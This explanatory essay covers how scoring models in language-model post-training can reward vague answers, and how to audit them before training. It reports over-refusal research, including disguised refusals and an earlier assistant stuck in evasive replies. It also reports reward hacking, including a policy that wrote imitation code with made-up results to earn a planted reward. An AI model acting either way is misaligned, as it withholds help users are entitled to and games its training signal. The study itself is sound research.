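# Scoring models that reward vague answers, and how to audit them before training

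## How scoring models are used to train language models

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of writing. At this stage it continues documents well but answers questions rather poorly. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, divides post-training into three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check.

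Developers use preference tuning because many requests have no single correct answer, and because people can often pick the better of two answers they could not have written. But people are slow and expensive, and a training run may require judgments on hundreds of thousands of answers, so developers use a second model, the scorer, for much of the judging. The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the next action (here, the next token). The policy learns from these judgments alone, so it can pick up the scorer's quirks. For example, if the scorer gives high scores to answers that sound sensible but contain little information, the policy can learn to write them.

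The usual unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that accompanies the book, gives an example about why the sky is blue. The chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". Some developers ask people for a finer grade, such as a place on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces these grades to chosen and rejected before training.

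### The kinds of scorer

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, with no explanation. Developers train it on preference pairs, in which a person or another AI system has chosen one of two answers, until it tends to give the chosen answer the higher number.

An LLM judge doesn't need to be trained as a reward model. Developers prompt a general language model to grade an answer or choose between two. According to Lambert, judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models, but they cost less to set up, and developers use them widely.

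Some scoring models have a reference answer to compare with and others don't, which matters a good deal. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes both methods in one training stage. A large Qwen model scored answers to some prompts against a reference, while a reward model trained on human preferences scored answers to others without one. Fixed rules, such as a check on format, covered a further group of prompts. A scoring model with a good reference can detect that an answer leaves out a fact. Without a reference, it has to rely on its own knowledge of that fact or on how the answer reads.

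A rubric grader scores an answer on several separate questions. In *AutoRule* (2025), a judge model checks an answer against each rule in a list and returns 1 or 0. The rule-based reward is the average, so an answer that satisfies three rules out of four scores 0.75. The method then adds an ordinary reward model's score. In *RLBFF*, an NVIDIA project, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to decide whether an answer meets a named principle such as clarity or accuracy. Rubrics make a verdict easier to inspect, but a vague answer can still get full marks if no rule asks for concrete detail.

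### Turning scores into preferences

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted chance that a judge would prefer A is about 69%, compared with 50% if the scores were equal.

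Only the difference between two scores matters, so a score has no fixed meaning of its own. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%. Wang and colleagues give the example of a score of −14.5, which one can interpret only by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Training fits a reward model's scores to people's choices between pairs of answers. For each pair, the developer computes a loss, −log sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected), and adjusts the model to reduce it. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if people chose A and 1.17 if they chose B, so a label that contradicts the model's current ranking causes a larger adjustment. The loss doesn't account for why people chose an answer, so if the chosen answers in the data happen to share some surface feature, the model can lower its loss by rewarding that feature.

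### Labelling pairs for direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on preferences, which is to raise the reward without letting the policy drift too far from where it began. They showed that the policy which best meets this aim fixes the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so one can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of scores. The loss for one pair is

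loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log( P(chosen) / Pref(chosen) ) − log( P(rejected) / Pref(rejected) ) ] )

Here P is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, Pref is the probability under a frozen reference copy (normally the policy as it stood before DPO), and the constant β controls how close the policy stays to the reference. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference copy. The update gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to the label.

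A scorer is used one step earlier, to decide which answer is chosen. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates vagueness with two answers to a prompt about the health benefits of regular exercise. The specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." It is vague because it makes broad statements where the question calls for concrete detail.

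Suppose the scorer gives the vague answer 1.2 and the specific one 0.4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a weak preference, with a 31% chance that a judge would prefer the specific answer. But the pipeline typically records only that the vague answer won, so a lead of 0.8 produces the same label as a lead of 8.

DPO starts with the policy and the reference identical, so the bracket in the loss is zero. If a pair is mislabelled so that the vague answer is preferred, each update on it raises the probability of the vague answer relative to the specific one. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the vague answer has risen by 2 and that of the specific answer has fallen by 3. The vague answer is now about seven times as likely as before, and the specific answer has a twentieth of its former probability. With β at 0.1, the bracket is 5 and the sigmoid has risen from 0.5 to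 0.62, so the loss has fallen. One such pair has little effect, but thousands of them, on different prompts, teach the policy to answer vaguely in general. The weighting makes this a little worse, because a policy that has learned from other pairs to favour detail gets a larger correction from each mislabelled one.

The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* that training can therefore widen the gap even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. A mislabelled pair, in which the vague answer is marked as chosen, may therefore do much of its harm by making the specific answer less likely, even if the policy never repeats the vague one.

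The DPO data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, included 125,000 pairs labeled by a GPT judge, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). For another 125,000 pairs, the developers used no scorer and took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a strong contrast between the two answers was critical to getting any benefit from DPO. Seeking a strong contrast makes sense if the answers differ in quality, but if the scorer is biased, a pipeline that selects pairs with large score gaps will also select pairs whose gaps come from that bias.

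Habits learned at this stage can persist through later training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with whatever the user asserts) more than doubled after DPO, and the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on the judge's pairs gave a lower rate than training only on the large-versus-small pairs, so the judge was not the main cause.

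### Filtering data and picking the best of N

Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use scores. The policy writes many answers to each prompt, often 10 to 30, the scorer marks them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on either the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. Lambert warns that ranking answers overall can favour easy prompts. A reward model's scores for different prompts also may not be comparable.

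In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score, without fine-tuning the model.

Both methods can make a rare fault common. If a policy writes a vague answer one time in ten, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts is vague is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. A scorer that always ranks vague answers first will therefore select a vague answer about 81% of the time.

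### Reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers throughout training, the scorer scores each one, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective is the average score minus β times a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL) for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy moves away from such answers.

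Many current systems use a group-relative method. The policy generates several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three specific answers score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and a vague one scores 1.2. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the vague answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and the specific ones get −0.8, −0.6 and −0.3. The update makes the vague answer more likely and all three specific answers less likely, including the best one. In the next round the policy generates more vague answers, and the scorer rewards those too. This feedback loop does not occur in DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

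### Where one can check the scorer before the policy changes

The earliest time to audit a scoring model is before it labels any data. Auditors can run it on pairs of answers that people have already ranked, including pairs with one specific answer and one vague one.

DPO offers a good second chance to check the labels, because they all exist before the first update. Anybody with access to the file can draw a sample and read the chosen answers beside the rejected ones. This can be quick. Wang and colleagues had three volunteers check 126 random samples of their training data, which took each of them under an hour. The volunteers checked whether a model had correctly extracted principles from written human feedback, which is easier to verify than overall quality. The majority agreed with the automatic label in 88.9% of cases, though agreement among the volunteers was only moderate. With filtered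 data, the equivalent check is to read what the scorer kept beside what it discarded.

Reinforcement learning is harder to inspect in advance, since the answers do not exist yet. Best-of-N sampling offers a partial check before training. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, the scorer picks the best, and a person reads the ones it picked. This check needs repeating during training, because the scorer may catch fewer wrong answers as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, cites a scorer without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

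It is hard to know how often companies do any of this. Lambert says the link between the instructions given to annotators, the data they produce and the finished model's behaviour is largely unaudited, because commercial pipelines are closed.

### Why an error in one direction is worse than noise

Suppose a scorer labels 1,000 pairs of answers, where the more specific answer in each pair is better, and gets 20% of them wrong. If the errors are random, 800 labels train the policy towards specific answers and 200 train it towards vague ones, so it still learns to be specific, but more slowly. If the scorer instead prefers the vague answer on all 200 medical questions and makes no other errors, the error rate is still 20%, but there are no correct labels on medical questions to offset the wrong ones. The policy can then learn to be vague about medicine and specific everywhere else.

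As a general rule, random errors in yes-or-no rewards shrink the learning signal by a factor J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate), where the false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that the scorer accepts and the false-negative rate is the share of good answers that it rejects. With both at 20%, J is 0.6, in line with the 600 above. Policies can still learn when many rewards are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

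In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic problems, where the correct reward is always known, and planted different faults in the scorer to compare their effects. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The same was true when the scorer wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the scorer gave full reward to any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean scorer. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

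The planted fault most similar to rewarding vagueness was a scorer that accepted wrong answers close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models produced. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so progress stalled below the level that clean training reached.

A policy can exploit a fault of this kind if it already produces the triggering feature occasionally and the feature is reliably rewarded. Language models plausibly produce vague answers often enough, since they write them unprompted, but whether those answers are rewarded depends on the scorer. Extending the results from arithmetic to open-ended questions is an inference, because these experiments used yes-or-no rewards and Gupta and Joshi mostly leave learned preference models out of their survey. Still, it would be odd if such scorers made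 only the harmless kind of error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), despite its optimistic title, acknowledges that the errors of model-based scorers are neither uniform nor independent.

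## What a vague answer is, and how it differs from a hedge, an abstention or a refusal

Vagueness is harder to detect than a planted fault such as a reward for the word "python", because it isn't tied to a particular word. It is also easy to confuse with other ways of not quite answering, such as expressing doubt or declining to help. Reward models score these differently, so a test of a scorer needs to distinguish them.

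A home cook asks an assistant what internal temperature makes chicken safe to eat. US food-safety guidance gives 74 °C (165 °F), measured at the thickest part. The assistant could reply in any of these ways.

| Form | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific answer | Gives the concrete detail the question calls for | "74 °C at the thickest part." |
| Vague answer | Makes broad statements that lack the concrete detail the question calls for | "Chicken should reach a suitable temperature throughout, as undercooked poultry carries health risks." |
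| Hedge | Words that express uncertainty about a claim that the answer still makes | "I'm not certain, but I think it's 74 °C." |
| Abstention | Admits to not knowing, without giving an answer | "I don't know the safe temperature." |
| Refusal | Declines to answer although an answer is possible | "I can't give advice on food safety." |
| Evasive answer | Appears to respond but withholds what the user asked for | "Food safety is important. Always wash your hands and keep raw meat away from other food." |

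The hedged answer gives the cook the temperature with a warning to check it. The abstention and the refusal leave the temperature out, but the cook can see that and look it up elsewhere. The vague answer also leaves it out, but with no sign that anything is missing, so a cook who reads quickly may think the question has been answered.

A hedge changes how firmly a claim is stated, while vagueness is about how much the claim rules out. An answer can be hedged, vague or both. The vague answer in the table sounds confident, but "a suitable temperature" rules out no figures, whereas "74 °C" rules out all but one. "I think it should probably reach a suitable temperature" is both hedged and vague.

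"Evasive" is the broadest of these terms. An evasive answer may be vague, but the one in the table gives concrete advice about hand-washing, which answers a different question. The word "withholds" doesn't imply a motive here. A model may leave out the temperature because training discouraged such detail or because it never learned the figure, and the text could be identical. Abstentions and refusals can also look the same. A model abstains because it lacks the knowledge and refuses because it is unwilling to answer, but "I can't answer that" could be either.

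### Partial compliance and disguised refusals

Two recent studies of how models decline requests offer labelling schemes for the ground between answering and refusing. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, sorted replies to potentially harmful requests into five strategies:

- a direct refusal, with no reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- redirection, which declines the request but offers related information
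- partial compliance
- full compliance

The new category is partial compliance, defined as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and contains no explicit refusal. The study's example is a sentence about unnamed processes that involve "several chemical reactions under varying temperature conditions".

Partial compliance can look exactly like the vague answer about chicken. The difference is that partial compliance withholds detail deliberately. This caused no difficulty for most of the study, because GPT-4o wrote the replies under instructions to hold back detail. But Zheng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify replies that nine models had written without such instructions, and a classifier given only the text can only infer intent. For those replies, the label is best read as "vague and cooperative in tone", whatever the cause. The nine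 models used partial compliance less often than the other ways of declining.

The scheme also has no category for hedges or abstentions. The prompt for writing the replies defines full compliance as free of "unnecessary limitations or hedging", so it is unclear where "I'm not certain, but I think it's 74 °C" would go. This would be a problem for an auditor who used the categories to label answers to factual questions, though it hardly matters in a study of guardrails.

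In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied false refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request because its wording resembles a harmful one. They found that some replies looked helpful but failed to do what the user wanted. They called this pseudo-compliance, though "disguised refusal" is perhaps a plainer name. In their example, a user asks how to shoot a goal in football. The model apologises that as an AI it has no physical abilities and cannot shoot goals, then offers some tips on practising technique.

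Under their instructions, human labellers count a reply as a refusal if it doesn't provide the requested information. They also count replies that seem helpful but give only surface-level advice and withhold the core of what the user wanted, and replies that dwell on risks or ethics and give advice that misses the request. By these rules, "Undercooked chicken can cause serious illness, so please take care and consult a professional" is a refusal, even though it doesn't explicitly decline the request.

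The choice of rules considerably affects how many replies count as compliant. Kim and Kim had five graduate students label 550 replies to harmless but risky-sounding prompts, and compared the results with three automatic methods. On one of the two prompt sets, the students judged that 58% of replies complied. An automatic judge with loose criteria, which counted any attempt to provide the information as compliance, gave 75%. A judge with strict criteria, written to catch disguised refusals, gave 60%. The strict judge also agreed best with the students on individual replies. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for WildGuard, an existing refusal classifier, and 0.48 for the loose judge. All the replies came from a single fine-tuned model, and each had only one human label, so it isn't known how often the students would have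 agreed with each other.

Unlike the students, the strict judge must label any reply containing a disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if the requested information follows. Taken literally, this rule would make "I'm no food-safety expert, but the thickest part should reach 74 °C" a refusal. Such cases were presumably rare in the sample, given the high agreement. Still, the students' instructions are better for separating vague answers from hedged ones.

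Refusals can be vague or specific. Kim and Kim removed the sentence that declined a harmful request and trained models on the remaining explanation of why the request was harmful. One set of explanations named the act, such as counterfeiting money, and the other replaced it with phrases like "this kind of behavior". A Llama model answered 80% of the harmless prompts in one test set after training on the specific explanations, and 66% after training on the generic ones. It complied with no more than 5% of harmful prompts in either case. So vague training text can make a model answer fewer harmless prompts, even when the text concerns requests the model should decline.

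### Hard cases

The definition of a vague answer depends on the phrase "the concrete detail the question calls for", which is hard to apply to several kinds of answer.

The first is a general overview that the user asked for. If the cook asks what to bear in mind when handling raw chicken, a sentence each on storage, hand-washing, chopping boards and cooking is an appropriate answer, though it gives little detail on any of them. The same text would be a poor answer to the question about temperature. An overview can also be vague if its points are empty. "Store it properly, handle it with care and cook it well" mentions storage, handling and cooking but doesn't tell the cook how to do any of them.

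"It depends" is a good start when a question leaves out something the answer needs. Nobody can say how long to roast a chicken without knowing its weight and the oven temperature. A useful response is to ask for the weight, or to name these factors and explain how they matter, for example with the rule of thumb of 45 minutes per kilogram plus 20 minutes at 190 °C. "Cooking times vary depending on several factors" is vague because it doesn't identify the factors. When a request is ambiguous, subjective, short of detail or based on a false premise, the strict judge used by Kim and Kim accepts general suggestions or clarifications as compliance if they come without a refusal or disclaimer. This seems right for detecting refusals, but it would also count the vague answer about cooking times as compliance.

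A short answer can be complete, though it is sometimes mistaken for a vague one. If a cook asks for the recommended temperature, "74 °C" is all they need. Three paragraphs on the importance of thorough cooking may be less useful. If the cook asks why that temperature is recommended, the answer also needs to give the reason.

A correct answer that is less precise than the reference is harder to judge. Suppose the reference answer for cooking meat is 73.9 °C and the model writes "about 75 °C". A scorer that demands a close numerical match might reject this, although it serves a cook just as well. A food scientist writing a heating protocol might need the exact figure. "Above 60 °C" is also true in a sense, but a cook who relied on it could serve undercooked meat. Reviewers can ask whether the missing precision would change what the person does or concludes. To do so, they have to guess who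 is asking, and two careful reviewers might guess differently.

Some questions also ask for detail that doesn't exist. If someone asks what chicken will cost in ten years, an exact price would be false precision, and a range with reasons is as specific as an honest answer can get. Other questions ask for detail that exists but that a responsible assistant should leave out, such as the steps for making a poison. A partially compliant reply to that request is vague by the definition above but may still be good, so calling an answer vague doesn't by itself mean it is bad.

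The same sentence can be a vague answer to one question and a complete answer to another, so a list of vague phrases or a minimum length will not detect vagueness reliably. A reviewer or scorer must first identify the details the question requires, then check whether the answer includes them.

### How reward models score hedged answers

Hedging is the easiest of these forms to test, because one can add an expression of doubt to an answer without changing the rest. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way. Four were recent and performed well on a standard benchmark, and one was an older model from 2023. The questions had known correct answers and came from four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Direct answers began "The answer is", and hedged answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

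They argue that a reward model which is capable of the task should rank the four possible answers in this order:

score(right, direct) ≥ score(right, hedged) ≥ score(wrong, hedged) ≥ score(wrong, direct)

For the chicken question, a plain "74 °C" should rank first, followed by a hedged "74 °C", a hedged "55 °C" and a plain "55 °C". The hedged "55 °C" ranks above the plain one because a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning.

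This order rewards lucky guesses, since a right answer scores best without a hedge even if the policy was unsure of it, but the penalty for confident mistakes offsets that reward. Suppose a right answer scores 3 without a hedge and 2 with one, a wrong answer scores 1 with a hedge and 0 without one, and the policy has a probability p of being right. A direct answer scores 3p on average, and a hedged one scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Hedging therefore scores higher when p is below one half, meaning the policy is more likely to be wrong than right. If the scorer swaps the last two answers, so that a wrong answer also scores higher without a hedge, a direct answer beats a hedged one in every case and the policy has no reason to express doubt.

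In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. The preference was sometimes nearly total, as when one leading model ranked the hedged version higher only 0.7% of the time on the mathematics questions. The exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on a dataset of questions with plausible wrong options.

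Adding a hedge to the right answer also reduced the reward models' accuracy at ranking it above a direct wrong answer, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9 points for the oldest model to 31 for the smallest of the recent ones. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the hedged right answer lost to a direct wrong one more often than it won. The recent models usually scored the right answer higher without a hedge even on questions they got wrong, so their preference for directness did not come only from their ability to identify the right answer.

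In 2024, Zhou and colleagues had already found that the people who label preference data are biased against text that expresses uncertainty, and Leng and colleagues had found that reward models give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence. The newer results show that the problem has persisted across several generations of reward models.

Fein and colleagues could remove much of this bias without retraining. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, or vector, h. The method takes the average vector for hedged answers, subtracts the average for direct ones, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that roughly corresponds to hedging. The method then removes the part of each answer's vector that lies along it:

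h_new = h − (p · h) p

Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of thousands, and p is (0, 1). If a direct answer has the vector (3, 1) and its hedged version has (3, 4), removing the part along p turns both into (3, 0), so the final layer gives them the same score. Real vectors are messier, and this removes only the part of the hedging signal that lies along p.

The change removed most of the average accuracy penalty for hedging a right answer, which fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at about 70% on average, so the change didn't seem to damage the models' general judgment. The models' scores also kept some useful sensitivity to the answer. On questions that a reward model ranked correctly, it still scored the direct version of the right answer higher, but on questions that it ranked wrongly, it now scored the hedged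 version higher in 18 of the 20 combinations.

These tests used one stock phrase at the start of short answers with known solutions. Real hedges vary more and often apply to one claim in a long answer. Some evidence suggests that the correction carries over to real hedges. When it changed which answer a reward model preferred on the broad benchmark, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as expressing somewhat more uncertainty (3.3 on a ten-point scale, up from 2.4). The experiments did not test whether the correction affects vague answers.

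Correcting one bias can also leave a scorer with the opposite one. Older reward models tended to favour long answers, and developers curated training data to stop this. Fein and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, then rewrote the right solutions to be nearly three times as long. The Allen Institute's model picked the right solution 81% of the time at normal length but only 56% of the time when it was long. The other three recent models showed smaller drops. The oldest model's accuracy rose from 50% to 84%, consistent with the older preference for length. The newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores on the broad benchmark, so they don't penalise length everywhere. In any case, how a scorer treats length is weak evidence of how it treats vagueness, since a vague answer can be short or long.

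### How people and reward models rank the ways of declining

Deliberately vague replies have had a more direct test. In the guardrail study, 480 people in the United States read 3,840 replies in total and rated each on seven-point scales. Each request came with a stated motive, either benign or malicious. For example, someone asking which documents prove a person's identity might be a notary or an identity thief. The results from Zheng and colleagues work out to these average ratings:

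| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

People liked full compliance best, even when playing someone with a malicious motive, and partial compliance came a clear second. They also rated how open the chatbot seemed about its decision on what to disclose. Replies designed to hide that they were holding something back scored about as well on this as refusals that gave reasons, which is a little worrying. It seems that many people don't notice when a cooperative-sounding reply leaves out the substance, or don't mind.

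These ratings also show that a vague reply looks good next to a refusal but poor next to a full answer. Similar vague text could therefore be chosen in one preference pair and rejected in another.

Zheng and colleagues then gave the same kinds of reply to five trained reward models and to GPT-4o as a judge. They often ranked partial compliance lowest among the ways of declining, and several models ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. This is nearly the reverse of the human order. But on requests that looked harmless, the reward models tended to favour full and partial compliance when the motive was benign, and direct and explained refusals when it was malicious. On requests that looked harmful, two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive.

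These requests were potentially harmful, so a reward model may have given a vague reply a low score because it scores open refusals higher. On ordinary questions, where there is no reason to refuse, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that scorers often give the vaguer of two answers the higher score. The low scores on harmful requests therefore don't show that reward models penalize vagueness in general.

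Human raters have also rewarded evasiveness. In 2022 Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described an assistant trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. They suggested that "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very high score on hostile prompts, and that this was easier to learn than being helpful. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reported that the earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They attributed this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. For the new work, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. "Evasive" here mostly meant stock refusals, which openly decline to answer, so these findings are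 not direct evidence that raters reward vague answers.

### Why a test for hedging cannot stand in for a test for vagueness

A scorer can penalize honest uncertainty and still reward vagueness. Suppose a scorer subtracts one point for any expression of doubt, subtracts nothing for missing detail, and adds a small bonus for sounding balanced. For the chicken question, it might give the specific answer 3.0, the hedged answer 2.0 and the vague answer 3.2. An auditor who tested for hedging would find the one-point penalty. They might then conclude that the scorer overrates confident claims and expect the specific answer to score highest, but the vague answer does.

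Fixing the hedging penalty would raise the hedged answer's score to 3.0, but the vague answer would still score highest. Conversely, a scorer might score vague and specific answers fairly but still penalize every admission of doubt.

The two faults therefore need different pairs of test answers. For hedging, the two answers make the same claim and differ only in their words of doubt. For vagueness, they sound equally confident, but one gives less detail. If both detail and confidence differ, the result can't show which one the scorer responded to.

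## Whether scorers prefer vague answers to specific ones

In the main direct test of this question, reward models preferred the vaguer of two answers about 61% of the time, while people chose it much less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, studied five features that might mislead a scorer: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer rewritten to differ mainly in that feature, and compared the scorers' choices with people's.

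### Making the pairs

The vagueness test used 100 questions about research in natural language processing. People had written 78 of them for an earlier dataset called KIWI, and the team generated the other 22 on similar subjects. The team chose scientific questions because they call for detailed answers, so a preference for vague answers would be a clear fault.

GPT-4o wrote the answers in three steps:

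1. It answered the question as helpfully as it could.
2. It rewrote the answer to be more general, mentioning a wider range of topics without much detail on any of them.
3. It rewrote the vague version to be precise and concrete, by going deeper into the most relevant topic at roughly the same length.

The scorers compared the answers from steps 2 and 3. One question asked how NLP researchers have studied generating clarification questions, which a system asks when a request is unclear. The vague answer calls this a "multifaceted research area" and makes one broad remark on each of several topics, including objectives, data, technology and evaluation. The specific answer describes the shift to transformer models such as BERT and says developers can fine-tune models on dialogues that contain ambiguities. Even this answer is only moderately specific, since the published extract names no study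 or result.

Comparing two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original answer, is meant to cancel out the changes GPT-4o makes without being asked. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) devised this double rewrite in *RATE* and tested it on film reviews. They measured whether beginning with a vowel affected a review's score, which it shouldn't, and added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel.

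One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the text again to begin with a vowel. The typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Over many reviews, the double rewrite gave an estimate near zero however many typos the team planted, while the single rewrite's estimate moved further from zero as the typos increased.

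The cancellation depends on two assumptions. GPT-4o's unrequested changes must be the same on average in both directions of rewriting, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the feature under test without interacting with it. Correcting typos meets the first assumption because GPT-4o does it in both directions.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is how often a scorer prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often its preference disagrees with the human majority. For N pairs:

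skew = (1/N) × Σ 1[ score(vague) > score(specific) ]

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ | 1[ scorer prefers vague ] − 1[ human majority prefers vague ] |

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so a narrow win for the vague version adds as much to the sum as a wide one.

"Miscalibration" normally describes probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The measure here is unrelated to that, and "disagreement rate" would have been a clearer name.

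An invented example with 100 pairs shows how the two measures differ:

| | People prefer vague | People prefer specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer prefers vague | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| Scorer prefers specific | 3 | 36 | 39 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The scorer's skew is 61%, compared with 15% for people. They disagree on 52 of the 100 pairs, so miscalibration is 52%. Only the scorer prefers the vague version in 49 of those pairs, and only people do in the other 3. The gap between the two skews is 46 points, which is smaller than the miscalibration because the 3 disagreements offset 3 of the 49.

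The scorer in the table does slightly worse on these pairs than random guessing, which would differ from people's choices about 50 times. Always picking the specific version would differ only 15 times.

High skew is not always a fault, because people may share the preference. In the structure test, models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred it too, so reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. Reward models showed little skew on jargon, preferring the version with more of it 47.5% of the time, but people preferred that version only 20.9% of the time, and miscalibration was above 50%.

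### What the scorers preferred

The test covered four reward models and three LLM judges. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their developers had trained all four on the same 80,000 preference pairs from a project called Skywork. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They saw the question and both answers, and could choose either answer or call a tie.

On vagueness, the reward models had a skew of about 61% and a miscalibration above 50%. This was one of their worst results, since they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time when averaged over all five features. The LLM judges, which have no trained reward head, also chose vague versions more often than people did, and they differed most from human preferences on length and vagueness.

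With only 100 pairs, the 61% skew has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it is fairly weak evidence that the reward models favour vague answers rather than being almost indifferent. The difference from human preferences is better supported. Indifference would also be a problem in training, because a scorer that rates vague and specific answers equally doesn't reward the policy for adding detail.

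These figures are averages over several scorers, which can hide differences between them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that judges from the Gemini and Llama families preferred answers padded with extra text, a Claude judge preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Judges may also differ widely on vagueness, so a developer should test the one they plan to use.

Three of the study's own authors judged each pair for vagueness, because the questions required knowledge of NLP, while crowdworkers judged the pairs for the other four features. The reported agreement on vagueness was 85.7%, the highest of the five, but the lowest possible score is 67%, because a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random between two answers would score 75% on average. A score of 85.7% on the 98 pairs with a clear majority means the three labellers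 were unanimous on 56 and split on 42.

On the same scale, agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, about what random choices would give. Some of the apparent miscalibration on those features may therefore come from noisy human labels. The result for vagueness is based on more consistent human labels.

### Looking for the cause in the training data

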